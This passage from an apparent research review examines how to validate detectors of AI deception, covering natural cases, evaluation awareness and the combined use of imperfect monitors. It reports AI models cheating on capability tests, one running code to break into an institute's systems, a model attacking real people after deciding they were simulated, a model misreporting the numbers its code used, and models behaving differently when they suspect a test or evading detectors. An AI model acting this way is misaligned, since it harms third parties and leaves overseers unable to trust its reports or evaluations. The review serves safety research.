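The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Apollo Research (2026) summarises it, already requires rigorous evaluations and safety margins that reflect the limits of the risk assessment. For a detector, a reasonable margin would start from the 26% rather than the observed failure rate of zero.

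### Whether natural cases can fill the gap

The best evidence for the last claim in the table would come from models that deceive without being trained or told to. Such cases are hard to use because they are rare and their labels are uncertain. Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour outside the laboratory has more possible explanations than behaviour in a constructed test. In 2025 they thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

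Other kinds of misbehaviour are now easier to find. AISI, the British institute that ran the sandbagging game, has studied models that cheat in its capability tests. In one case, a faulty setup had made a hacking task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. AISI built a monitor to find cheating and estimated how much it missed by running it on examples that staff had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower limits. The same method would work for a deception detector, but it would probably underestimate how much the detector misses, because people can label only the cases they notice.

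Anthropic's four break-ins are too few to establish much about a detector. Even one that caught all four could have a true miss rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The cases are also not independent, since all four happened in tests from one outside supplier.

A natural case may also be hard to label even after a long investigation. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This could be self-serving reasoning, or the model may not have used what it knew while it was working. A researcher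 would have to decide between these explanations to label the reasoning as honest or deceptive.

The most promising natural cases may be false reports by agents, because the record of an agent's work shows what it did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes solutions in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code, with differences large enough to change what the solution did. A researcher could collect such reports, confirm each falsehood from the code, and use the same model's accurate reports as controls. The researcher would still need to separate careless mistakes from lies, perhaps by checking whether the false numbers consistently made the work look better.

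### When the model suspects a test

Every test described so far assumes that a model behaves and computes the same way in the test as it would in use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that a model that recognises a safety test might underperform or appear better behaved than it is, which matters because many policies depend on the results. Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

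A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, and there is little evidence on the effect. Peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a few days on this, used one environment, and calls the work very tentative.

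Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that examine the model's internals. An automated judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research had already seen so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

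A model that detects signs of a test may not misbehave, which leaves fewer lies for validating a detector, and those lies may be unrepresentative. Cooney and colleagues also raise the possibility that a capable model could tell easily detected lies during the test and save subtler ones for later. They know of no study of this for lie detection.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also inflate a detector's score, even when the model isn't behaving strategically. Suppose the deceptive cases come from contrived scenarios, 96% of which make the model suspect a test, while the honest cases are everyday chats, 5% of which do. A detector that responded only to this suspicion would have an AUROC of 0.955. In real use, where neither lies nor honest answers come from contrived scenarios, it would do no better than guessing.

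Researchers can guard against this by making the honest scenarios as contrived as the deceptive ones and checking that suspicion is about as common in both groups. They can also add or remove a line announcing a test and see whether the detector's scores change. If a model misbehaves despite suspecting a test, Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating this as important evidence of a failure, even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

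Activation-based detectors can also fail when a model has been trained to evade them, so good results on models without such training don't show that a detector would withstand it.

### Using a detector before anyone has shown that it is general

A detector that meets none of the higher standards may still be useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will be one helpful tool among many. A detector can fulfil the weak hope just by responding to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. They consider the strong hope far beyond what current methods can achieve, but the weak hope plausible.

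Pressure to find extra signals is also growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded that no single safeguard against backdoors is sufficient and that organisations should combine several.

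Combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the probe's 20,038 alarms, of which about one in 500 is genuine, go to a second monitor that recognises 90% of the lies and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 36 genuine alarms and 200 false ones remain, so roughly one in seven is now genuine. If the same unusual but harmless answers mislead both monitors, most of this improvement could disappear. Developers therefore need to test the pair together, because separate error rates don't show how often both are wrong on the same answers.

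A detector's usefulness also depends on whether the auditor wants to confirm a suspicion or rule it out. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular model is concealing a goal, and has a detector that flags 40% of such models and 2% of honest ones. An alarm raises the estimate to 83%, which would justify a thorough investigation. If the detector raises no alarm, the estimate falls only to 13%. To bring it below 5%, the detector would have to flag about 80% of the models that conceal a goal.

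Those figures depend on detection rates that an auditor can't be sure apply to an unfamiliar model. If the detector catches only 10% of concealing models, an alarm raises the estimate to 56% and silence lowers it to 19%. An alarm would still be worth investigating, but silence would give almost no reason to trust the model.
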